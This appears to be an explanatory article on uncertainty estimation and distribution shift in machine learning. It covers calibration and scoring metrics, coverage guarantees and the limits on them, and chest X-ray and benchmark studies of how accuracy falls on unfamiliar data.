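# Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in AI: Where Current Methods Fall Short

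## What uncertainty estimates and distribution shift are

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a single prediction. An uncertainty estimate gives the chance that a prediction is wrong or indicates how far off it may be, such as a 70% probability of rain or a range of 82–88°F for tomorrow's high. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. In an example from Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), a driving system trained on San Francisco's roads has probably never processed snow, but will encounter plenty of it in a Boston winter. Researchers study the two together because errors become more common under shift, so users most need uncertainty estimates then, and because estimates that worked on familiar data may also fail.

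### From an input to a probability

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits in a reader of handwritten zip codes. The image enters as a grid of numbers. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer, using constants (its parameters) that training has set, and ends with ten raw scores $s_0, \dots, s_9$, one per digit. A last step, the softmax, makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one:

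$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model predicts the digit with the largest $p_k$. That $p_k$ is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the prediction being correct.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the figure is correct. Training pushes the network towards accurate answers, so, as Rudner and Toner point out, answers scored at 99.9% need not be right more often than answers scored at 95%. Training does penalise confident mistakes on the training data, but this is a weak check on confidence anywhere else. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The sum-to-one rule also leaves no room for "none of the above". If a squashed bug covers the digit, the ten probabilities still add up to 100%, and one of them may be large. Developers cannot easily add an eleventh class for other images, since they would need training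 examples of everything that isn't a digit.

When the answer is a quantity, the model can give an interval. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case as $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the model has both $f$ and $\sigma$ right, the interval $f(x) \pm 1.96\sigma$ contains the true value in 95% of cases, a percentage called the interval's coverage.

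People want these figures because they have decisions to make. A doctor would treat a patient whose scan shows a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one at 30%, though a classifier would label both "probably healthy". Decision theory makes the reasoning exact. For each action $a$, multiply the loss $L(a,y)$ under each possible truth $y$ by the predicted probability of that truth, add up, and choose the action with the smallest total:

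$$\mathbb{E}[L(a,y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, L(a,y)$$

Suppose that a follow-up test carries a loss of 1 unit and always finds the disease, while a missed case carries a loss of 100. If $p$ is the probability of disease, not testing has an expected loss of $100p$, so the doctor should test whenever $p$ exceeds 1%. The patient at 30% gets the test and the patient at 0.1% goes home. Now suppose that patients scored at 0.1% actually have the disease 5% of the time. The doctor still sends them home, at an expected loss of 5 units each, and nothing shows that the scores are wrong. The predicted probability can also trigger abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person or a fallback. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class may go unquestioned, whereas high reported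 uncertainty lets someone step in.

The loss also determines how to measure uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. If the loss is squared error, this is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, it is the Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when every class is equally likely.

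### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates both with roulette. A gambler who knows exactly how a wheel behaves still cannot predict the next spin because of aleatoric uncertainty. A gambler at an unfamiliar wheel also has epistemic uncertainty about how often each number comes up, which watching enough spins would remove.

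To put numbers on the two, researchers usually take several models that all fit the training data, or a probability distribution over one model's parameters $\theta$, and split the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[Y; \theta \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

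Here $D$ is the training data. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic term is a mutual information that grows as the models disagree. If two models both give a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia, the total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

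Researchers dispute how cleanly aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate, and they partly disagree about what the terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner for which only 0% and 100% remain plausible as the probability of an outcome. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum, since the data have ruled out everything in between. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar cases the training set held. The split also depends on how the problem is set up, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss looks like pure chance until somebody measures the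 coin's physical state. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring extra features can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible.

In a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, where 1 would mean that both put the inputs in the same order. The aleatoric estimates picked out unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, although unfamiliar inputs are the standard example of epistemic uncertainty. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture that was one-fifth photographs of house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the familiar images. Disagreement among $M$ models can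 add at most $\log M$ to the entropy, however strange the input, and if all five networks extrapolate to the same wrong answer, the epistemic term is close to zero. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system needs a separate estimate of whether the input belongs to its domain, which they call domain uncertainty.

Another position paper, *Position* (2025), would keep epistemic estimates but treat them as lower bounds, because they leave out the model's own bias. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such estimates can be trusted locally if they are calibrated. The lower-bound reading is safer for someone using the estimates, who would take care when one is high but treat a low one as only weak evidence that the input resembles the training data.

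### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a data source by its joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which gives how often each input $x$ occurs with each correct answer $y$. It factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes which inputs arrive and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which answers go with them. Either factor can change, for example when a classifier that learned to read chest X-rays at one hospital is used at another.

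**Covariate shift** occurs when the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, if the hospital buys a new scanner, the pixel values change but a given patient's correct diagnosis does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives another example, a camera system trained by day and used at night.

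Distribution shift can severely reduce a model's performance. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell COVID-19 from healthy chests on 300 images from one Fujifilm model at one Spanish hospital. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). At a second hospital, AUC fell by 0.098 on the same Fujifilm model, by 0.189 on a Carestream machine, and by 0.335 on a General Electric machine, where the network was left guessing. Each test set held only 94 images, so the sizes of these drops are imprecise. Expert radiologists labelled every image by the same criteria, so a change in diagnostic standard is unlikely to explain the drops. A network trained on images from one model of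 machine can fail on images from another even when the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same.

Next, suppose the classifier moves to a hospital where radiologists require a larger heart, relative to the chest, before they call it enlarged. The same image can then have a different correct answer. This is **conditional shift**: the relation between input and correct answer changes, even if the inputs look the same. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that it is the main obstacle for chest X-ray models. They trained networks on several public datasets and tested each on the others. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs transferred well, while "infiltration" transferred worst, with results that flipped between an American and a Spanish dataset. They reason that if only the images had changed,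 it would be odd for over half the findings to transfer well and the rest to vary so much. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues found that the scanner mattered more than the hospital, but the two results are compatible because Menéndez Fernández-Miranda's group held fixed the labelling criteria, the factor that Cohen and colleagues blame.

Conditional shift may leave no trace in the images, so someone has to check the answers as well as the inputs to detect it reliably. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it is meant to learn.

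Finally, patients arrive with a new disease. This is **semantic shift**, where inputs belong to none of the classes the system knows. *From Hume to Wuhan* gives the example of December 2019, when classifiers for respiratory illness might have had classes for tuberculosis and pneumonia but could not have had one for COVID-19. The softmax would still divide 100% of the probability among the old classes. Because COVID-19's signs on an X-ray overlap with those of other viral infections, the classifier could easily mislabel it as pneumonia with high confidence.

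Terms vary between authors. Many call conditional shift "concept shift", and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that computer-vision researchers often use "concept" and "semantic" interchangeably. It helps to ask whether a new class has appeared or an old class has changed meaning.

### Staying accurate and raising a flag

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. OOD generalisation means staying accurate on OOD inputs. OOD detection means flagging them instead of answering as usual.

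A hospital with a new scanner needs its classifier to generalise to the new images. A detector that flagged every image from the scanner as out-of-distribution would be correct, but it would leave the radiologists without a working system. When the disease is new, a classifier that has no class for it can at best flag the image. *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* tried this with a model trained only on X-rays of normal chests and bacterial pneumonia. X-rays from SARS, MERS and COVID-19 patients matched both known classes poorly enough to fall below a set threshold.

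Whether a system should generalise to unfamiliar inputs or flag them depends on the question it answers. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, built a system at Google that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal, then tested it on tuberculosis and COVID-19, two diseases new to it. It is reasonable to expect this system to generalise, because "abnormal" is the correct answer even for a disease it has never seen. Neither generalising nor flagging helps much when the diagnostic standard changes, because the image is familiar and the old answer is now wrong.

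### Why the usual test hides shift

Developers usually shuffle a pool of labelled cases, train a model on some and test it on the rest. The shuffle makes the cases exchangeable, meaning that swapping any training case with any test case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeable cases need not be independent, just as an ace dealt early from a shuffled deck leaves fewer for later. Test cases can also be exchangeable with calibration cases, the held-out examples developers use to adjust an uncertainty estimate.

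Exchangeability makes the test score a fair guide to further cases from the same pool. Shuffling the cases before splitting them guarantees exchangeability whatever the pool contains, so a good score is no evidence that next year's patients, or another hospital's, will resemble the pool. The test can also reward shortcuts. If the sickest patients in the pool have tubes and drains in view, a network can learn to recognise the tubes and still score well, because the test images contain them too. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found COVID-19 classifiers that were accurate on sources they had seen and poor on others, and traced the gap to features such as differences between X-ray machines.

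Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, measured the gap across four large public datasets. They split each dataset by patient, so that no patient was in both the training and held-out sets, and trained seven network designs on each. These are the AUCs for one design, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels. Figures in bold are for held-out patients from the dataset the model was trained on.

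| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

A developer with only the Maryland data would report 0.921 and have no reason to expect 0.516 at Stanford. The decision thresholds also failed on new data. With thresholds set on Maryland patients, the same network caught 99.9% of positives in the Spanish data but correctly cleared only 0.5% of negatives, so it reported nearly every finding on nearly every image. A separate network could tell the four datasets apart almost perfectly from pixels alone, so each dataset has a signature that a model could exploit as a shortcut. Scanners probably don't account for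 the whole drop. Some of it may come from differences in what the labels mean at each site, since two radiologists who checked 120 images from each of two of the datasets each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

Testing on a random split can also make uncertainty estimates look more reliable than they are. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy on that split, the match has been shown only for the pool of data the split was drawn from. Rudner and Toner stress that no guarantee extends to data that differ in meaningful ways. To detect the problem before deployment, a developer has to break exchangeability deliberately by holding out all the data from one hospital, scanner or year.

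Developers mainly estimate uncertainty with recalibrated single networks, ensembles, Bayesian neural networks, conformal prediction, out-of-distribution detectors or, for language models, confidence scores drawn from the model itself.

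## Measuring whether stated confidence is right

A single answer cannot show whether its confidence was right. If a system gives 70% and the answer turns out wrong, the system may still be well calibrated, because 30% of such answers should be wrong. Developers therefore collect many answers, record which were right, and compare that record with the confidence. Suppose two systems each answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right:

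| | Confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| System B | 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| | 40% | 40 | 19 (47.5%) |

System A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. System B is overconfident on 60 cases and underconfident on the other 40. B is still more useful, because its confidence figures separate answers that are usually right from answers that are wrong about half the time.

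### Expected calibration error

Most papers report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$, take the gap between the share of answers that are right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

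$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

All of System A's predictions fall in one bin, which has no gap, so its ECE is 0. System B has a gap of 5 points on 60% of its cases and 7.5 points on the other 40%, so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.075 = 0.06$.

A scores best on this measure, but any system could match it by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, where half the answers were right on average. Assigning every answer a confidence of 50% produced an ECE of 0, though it gave no information about which answers were right. Conversely, in *JUCAL*'s experiments, one way of combining several networks came second overall but was among the worst on ECE.

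A low ECE does have practical value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that someone who puts calibrated probabilities into the expected-loss rule does as well as anyone could with those figures alone. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, trusting a miscalibrated system lowers the expected payoff by at most twice its true ECE, or 0.12 for System B. But both results compare a decision-maker only with the best possible user of the same figures, and even the best user of System A's figures would have to treat all 100 cases alike.

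### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Each of System A's 70 right answers scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and each of its 30 wrong answers scores $0.7^2 = 0.49$, for an average of 0.21. System B's total is $51(0.01) + 9(0.81) + 19(0.36) + 21(0.16) = 18$, an average of 0.18, so B now does better than A.

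Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[r_i \log c_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-c_i)\big]$$

With natural logarithms, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.54.

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot improve the expected score by reporting a different one, and strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the system reports $c$, the expected score is

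$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c = q$. If the score used the plain distance $|c - r|$ instead of the squared distance, the expected score for $q = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$. A developer who chose systems by this rule would favour ones that state 100% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. ECE fails the strict test for a different reason. It is zero when a system states the true probabilities, but also when the system gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

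The choice between the Brier score and log loss depends mostly on how heavily confident mistakes should be penalised. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.9% the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 100% log loss is infinite. Log loss suits uses where a confident mistake would be disastrous, but a few such mistakes can dominate the average.

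To see why B beats A, group the answers by confidence. Let $n_k$ answers share the confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be the share of them that are right. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k\, a_k(1-a_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement term is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. System A scores 0 for calibration and 0.21 for refinement, while System B scores about 0.004 and 0.176. A developer could remove B's calibration term by relabelling its 90% cases as 85% and its 40% cases as 47.5%. No relabelling can improve A's score, because A gives every case the same label.

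In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used a similar split to recheck a recommendation by Gupta and Ramdas (2022). They had compared several ways of adjusting an image classifier's probabilities, using calibration error alone, and recommended a form of histogram binning. Resin reran the comparison on seven networks. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, the recommended method cut the calibration term to a seventh of its original size, but it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of wrong answers from 4.9% to 11%. On the hundred-class CIFAR-100, wrong answers rose from 22.5% to 51.7%.

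The Brier score can also mislead. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing scores from different datasets, because the $q(1-q)$ term depends on how predictable the cases are. In Hoessly's simulations, exactly correct probabilities had a median score of 0.168 in one population, while probabilities that were 10 points too high scored 0.064 in another. A low score does not prove good calibration either, since an error of 10 points adds only 0.01. A system that gives 45% and is always wrong scores 0.20, slightly better than System A. Similarly, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that a language model had its worst ECE in Chinese but nearly its best Brier score outside English. A Brier score therefore needs a baseline from the same data, usually the score for giving the overall accuracy $\bar{a}$ every time. This baseline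 is $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$, which is 0.21 in the example.

Two papers' Brier scores may also be on different scales, because only some authors sum the squared errors over every class probability when there are many classes.

### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

Users often mainly want to know which answers to check. The AUC from the chest X-ray studies, also written AUROC, can measure how well confidence identifies them. Here it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The example has $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In System B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,071 pairs and ties in 858, so the AUROC is $(1{,}071 + 429)/2{,}100 = 0.71$. In System A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs also use AUROC, often with FPR95,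 the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. When AUROC is used to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, it also doesn't show how many answers are wrong, so a system with 30 mistakes can have the same AUROC as one with three.

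The risk-coverage curve brings the mistakes back in. Suppose the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, and let $e_i$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those it gives:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

The curve plots this risk against the share of cases answered. Researchers call that share "coverage", which is different from the coverage of an interval. System B can answer all 100 cases and get 30% wrong, or answer only the 60 confident ones and get 15% wrong. System A can only answer all the cases or none. The best threshold depends on how harmful mistakes and abstentions are.

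Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If one of 100 answers is wrong and has the highest confidence, the risk is 100% when the system answers one case, 50% when it answers two, and so on, and the area is about 0.052. If the mistake ranks fiftieth, the area is about 0.007, a seventh as large. The paper proposes a new measure, AUGRC, which divides the mistakes among answered cases by all cases, answered or not, so System B's 15% becomes 9 undetected mistakes per 100 cases. Under AUGRC, the mistake ranked first counts only about twice as much as the one ranked fiftieth. Switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

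An estimator can score well on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC even if its confidence doesn't reflect the answer. Xia and colleagues also simulated an estimator that used each question's actual difficulty but ignored the answer given. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator could help a user decide which questions to send to an expert, but not choose between two different answers to the same question.

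### Scoring intervals

When the answer is a quantity, the system gives a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each true value $y_i$. Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside, is easy to game on its own, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the truth. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found a milder version in practice: some intervals from Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method, reached full coverage by growing to twice the target's entire range. Coverage therefore needs the average width beside it. The Winkler score combines the two. For intervals meant to miss a share $\alpha$ of the time,

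$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[(u_i - l_i) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d_i\Big]$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from $y_i$ to the nearer bound, or zero if $y_i$ is inside. For 95% intervals, $\alpha = 0.05$, so each unit of distance outside costs 40.

Suppose three forecasters predict each day's high temperature, and each claims 95% coverage. The first gives intervals 6°F wide that miss on 5% of days, by 2°F on average, for an average Winkler score of $6 + 0.05 \times 40 \times 2 = 10$. The second gives intervals 50°F wide that never miss, and scores 50. The third gives intervals 2°F wide that miss on half of days, again by 2°F on average, and scores 42. The Winkler score is proper for central intervals, which leave equal chances above and below, so forecasters gain nothing on average by reporting a wider or narrower interval than the one they believe.

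### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the bins fall. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one whose outcome never happens and one whose outcome always does. A model that gives 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its outputs change to 49.9% and 50.1%, a difference no user would notice, the exact ECE rises to 0.499. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two outputs, so the binned ECE is also 0.499. With 15 bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0.

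Real models' confidence scores rarely fall so neatly on a bin boundary, and a large calibration error usually stays large when the bins change. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed the ECE of two language models with 5 to 25 bins, and both were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English at every setting. The choice of bins matters more when the error is small or when developers compare methods with similar scores. Some newer measures avoid bins. Smooth calibration error, which Gopalan and Hu describe, changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly. The estimator in *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier, but it has its own bias wherever that classifier misjudges whether confidence is too high or too low.

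Small test sets inflate ECE. It uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of a real image classifier. On test sets of 200 cases with 15 equal-width bins, ECE was consistently large even though the true error was zero. The bias is worst for well-calibrated models, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a slightly better one. For ten real networks, they also compared which of three recalibration methods each measure would favour. Binned ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and a less biased version did so for seven. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases rather than bins of equal width.

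The 100 cases in the example are also too few for firm conclusions. A perfectly calibrated system that stated 90% confidence on 60 cases and 40% on the other 40 would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone, so System B's 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Its lead of 0.03 on the Brier score has a standard error of about 0.02 and might disappear on another 100 questions.

### Averages that hide a badly served group

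Suppose a system reports 80% confidence in its prediction for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 82% of the 900 who have no history of lung surgery and for 62% of the 100 who have one. Its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, so its ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups.

Intervals have the same problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each patient's particular features $x$:

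$$\text{marginal: } P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{conditional: } P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $C(x)$ is the interval for a patient with features $x$. If 5% of patients are under 25, a method can reach 95% marginal coverage even if every interval for that group misses the true value.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers. Overall coverage was on target, but standard methods fell short for the group expected to be at highest risk in 57 of 68 combinations of group, forecasting model and target level. Groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity fell short by an average of 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups had no average shortfall. At a 90% target, the intervals covered 33 of 40 visits by patients with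 the more severe dementia scores, three fewer than the target, which would be weak evidence on its own. Lawal and colleagues also found groups with below-average coverage in engineering data.

Searching for the worst group can itself create a false alarm. If a method truly covers 95% in each of 20 groups of 40 cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one group will show measured coverage of 87.5% or less. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a test that scans slices of the data for the lowest coverage similarly overstates the failure when test data are scarce. Developers should therefore name the groups before they look at the results.

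### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A coverage guarantee for each individual patient would be better, but finite data cannot support one without assumptions about how outcomes vary. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem showing this, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the data source. Consider a new patient with continuous measurements such as weight and blood pressure, so that no earlier patient matches exactly. A second, imaginary world is identical to the real one, except that every patient within a tiny distance of this one has the same outcome, $y$. If that region is small enough, a finite training set will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same interval. The guarantee also holds in the second world, so the interval must contain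 $y$ about 95% of the time. Since $y$ could be any number, the interval must contain every number about 95% of the time, which makes its expected length infinite.

This argument does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. It also does not apply when one can assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, because those patients' outcomes then provide information about the new patient. With enough data, coverage at each input can approach the target, but this depends on the similarity assumption, which the developer must defend.

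Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage would achieve this. They miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those patients were in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. These intervals are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups chosen in advance.

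### What to ask a developer for

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical models and consider four things essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by the harm they do. At ADNEX's usual 10% threshold, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

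For uncertainty estimates more generally, a buyer or reviewer should ask for at least these:

1. The accuracy, the number of test cases and their source, with results from at least one hospital, machine or year that the developer kept out of training.
2. A plot of accuracy against confidence with the number of cases in each bin. If the developer quotes an ECE, it should come with the binning rule and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would get on a test set of that size.
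3. The Brier score or log loss, beside the score for giving the overall accuracy every time.
4. The AUROC for right against wrong answers, and the risk-coverage curve.
5. For intervals, the coverage, average width and Winkler score at the same target level.
6. The same figures for groups that the developer named before testing, with case counts and margins of error.

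## Estimating how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar data

It is hard to predict how far accuracy will fall on unfamiliar data, partly because two models with the same test score can lose very different amounts of accuracy.

### Why accuracy falls

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink is good evidence in the training images, since the doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored it would score worse on an ordinary test. But if a clinic runs the network before any doctor has examined the patient, the photograph won't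 have ink marks for the network to use.

A model can also fail because of underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, so the test cannot show which of them will work elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Let $I$ be the number of people infected, $\beta$ the daily rate of transmission and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease,

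$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

The early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and 4.5% under the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ from which fitting started.

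Image classifiers have the same problem. The group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do best on the pixelated ones.

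Models with similar calibration on familiar data can also differ in calibration on unfamiliar data. In one set of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, the networks differed only in the seed of their final training stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration plots on each of four familiar camera types but clearly different plots on a fifth. Checking calibration only on the familiar cameras would have given no reason to prefer either network. The plots for the fifth camera type are less precise because they are based on only 287 images.

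Retraining a model with several random seeds helps distinguish the two causes. If every copy fails in the same way at a held-out hospital, the training data probably contain a shortcut that all the copies learned, and the developer needs different data. If only some copies fail, the same training data can produce a better model, and the developer can use the held-out hospital to choose one. The chosen copy then needs testing at another hospital, because selecting it by its score at the first one biases that score upwards.

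### What the benchmarks found

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals for a tumour detector, new camera traps for a wildlife classifier and new customers for a model that rates product reviews. On each dataset, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. In one task, identifying land use from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, even though the training data included both regions.

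We cannot tell from WILDS how often real shifts reduce performance this much, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which performance fell. They left out several on which it did not fall appreciably, including one for recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

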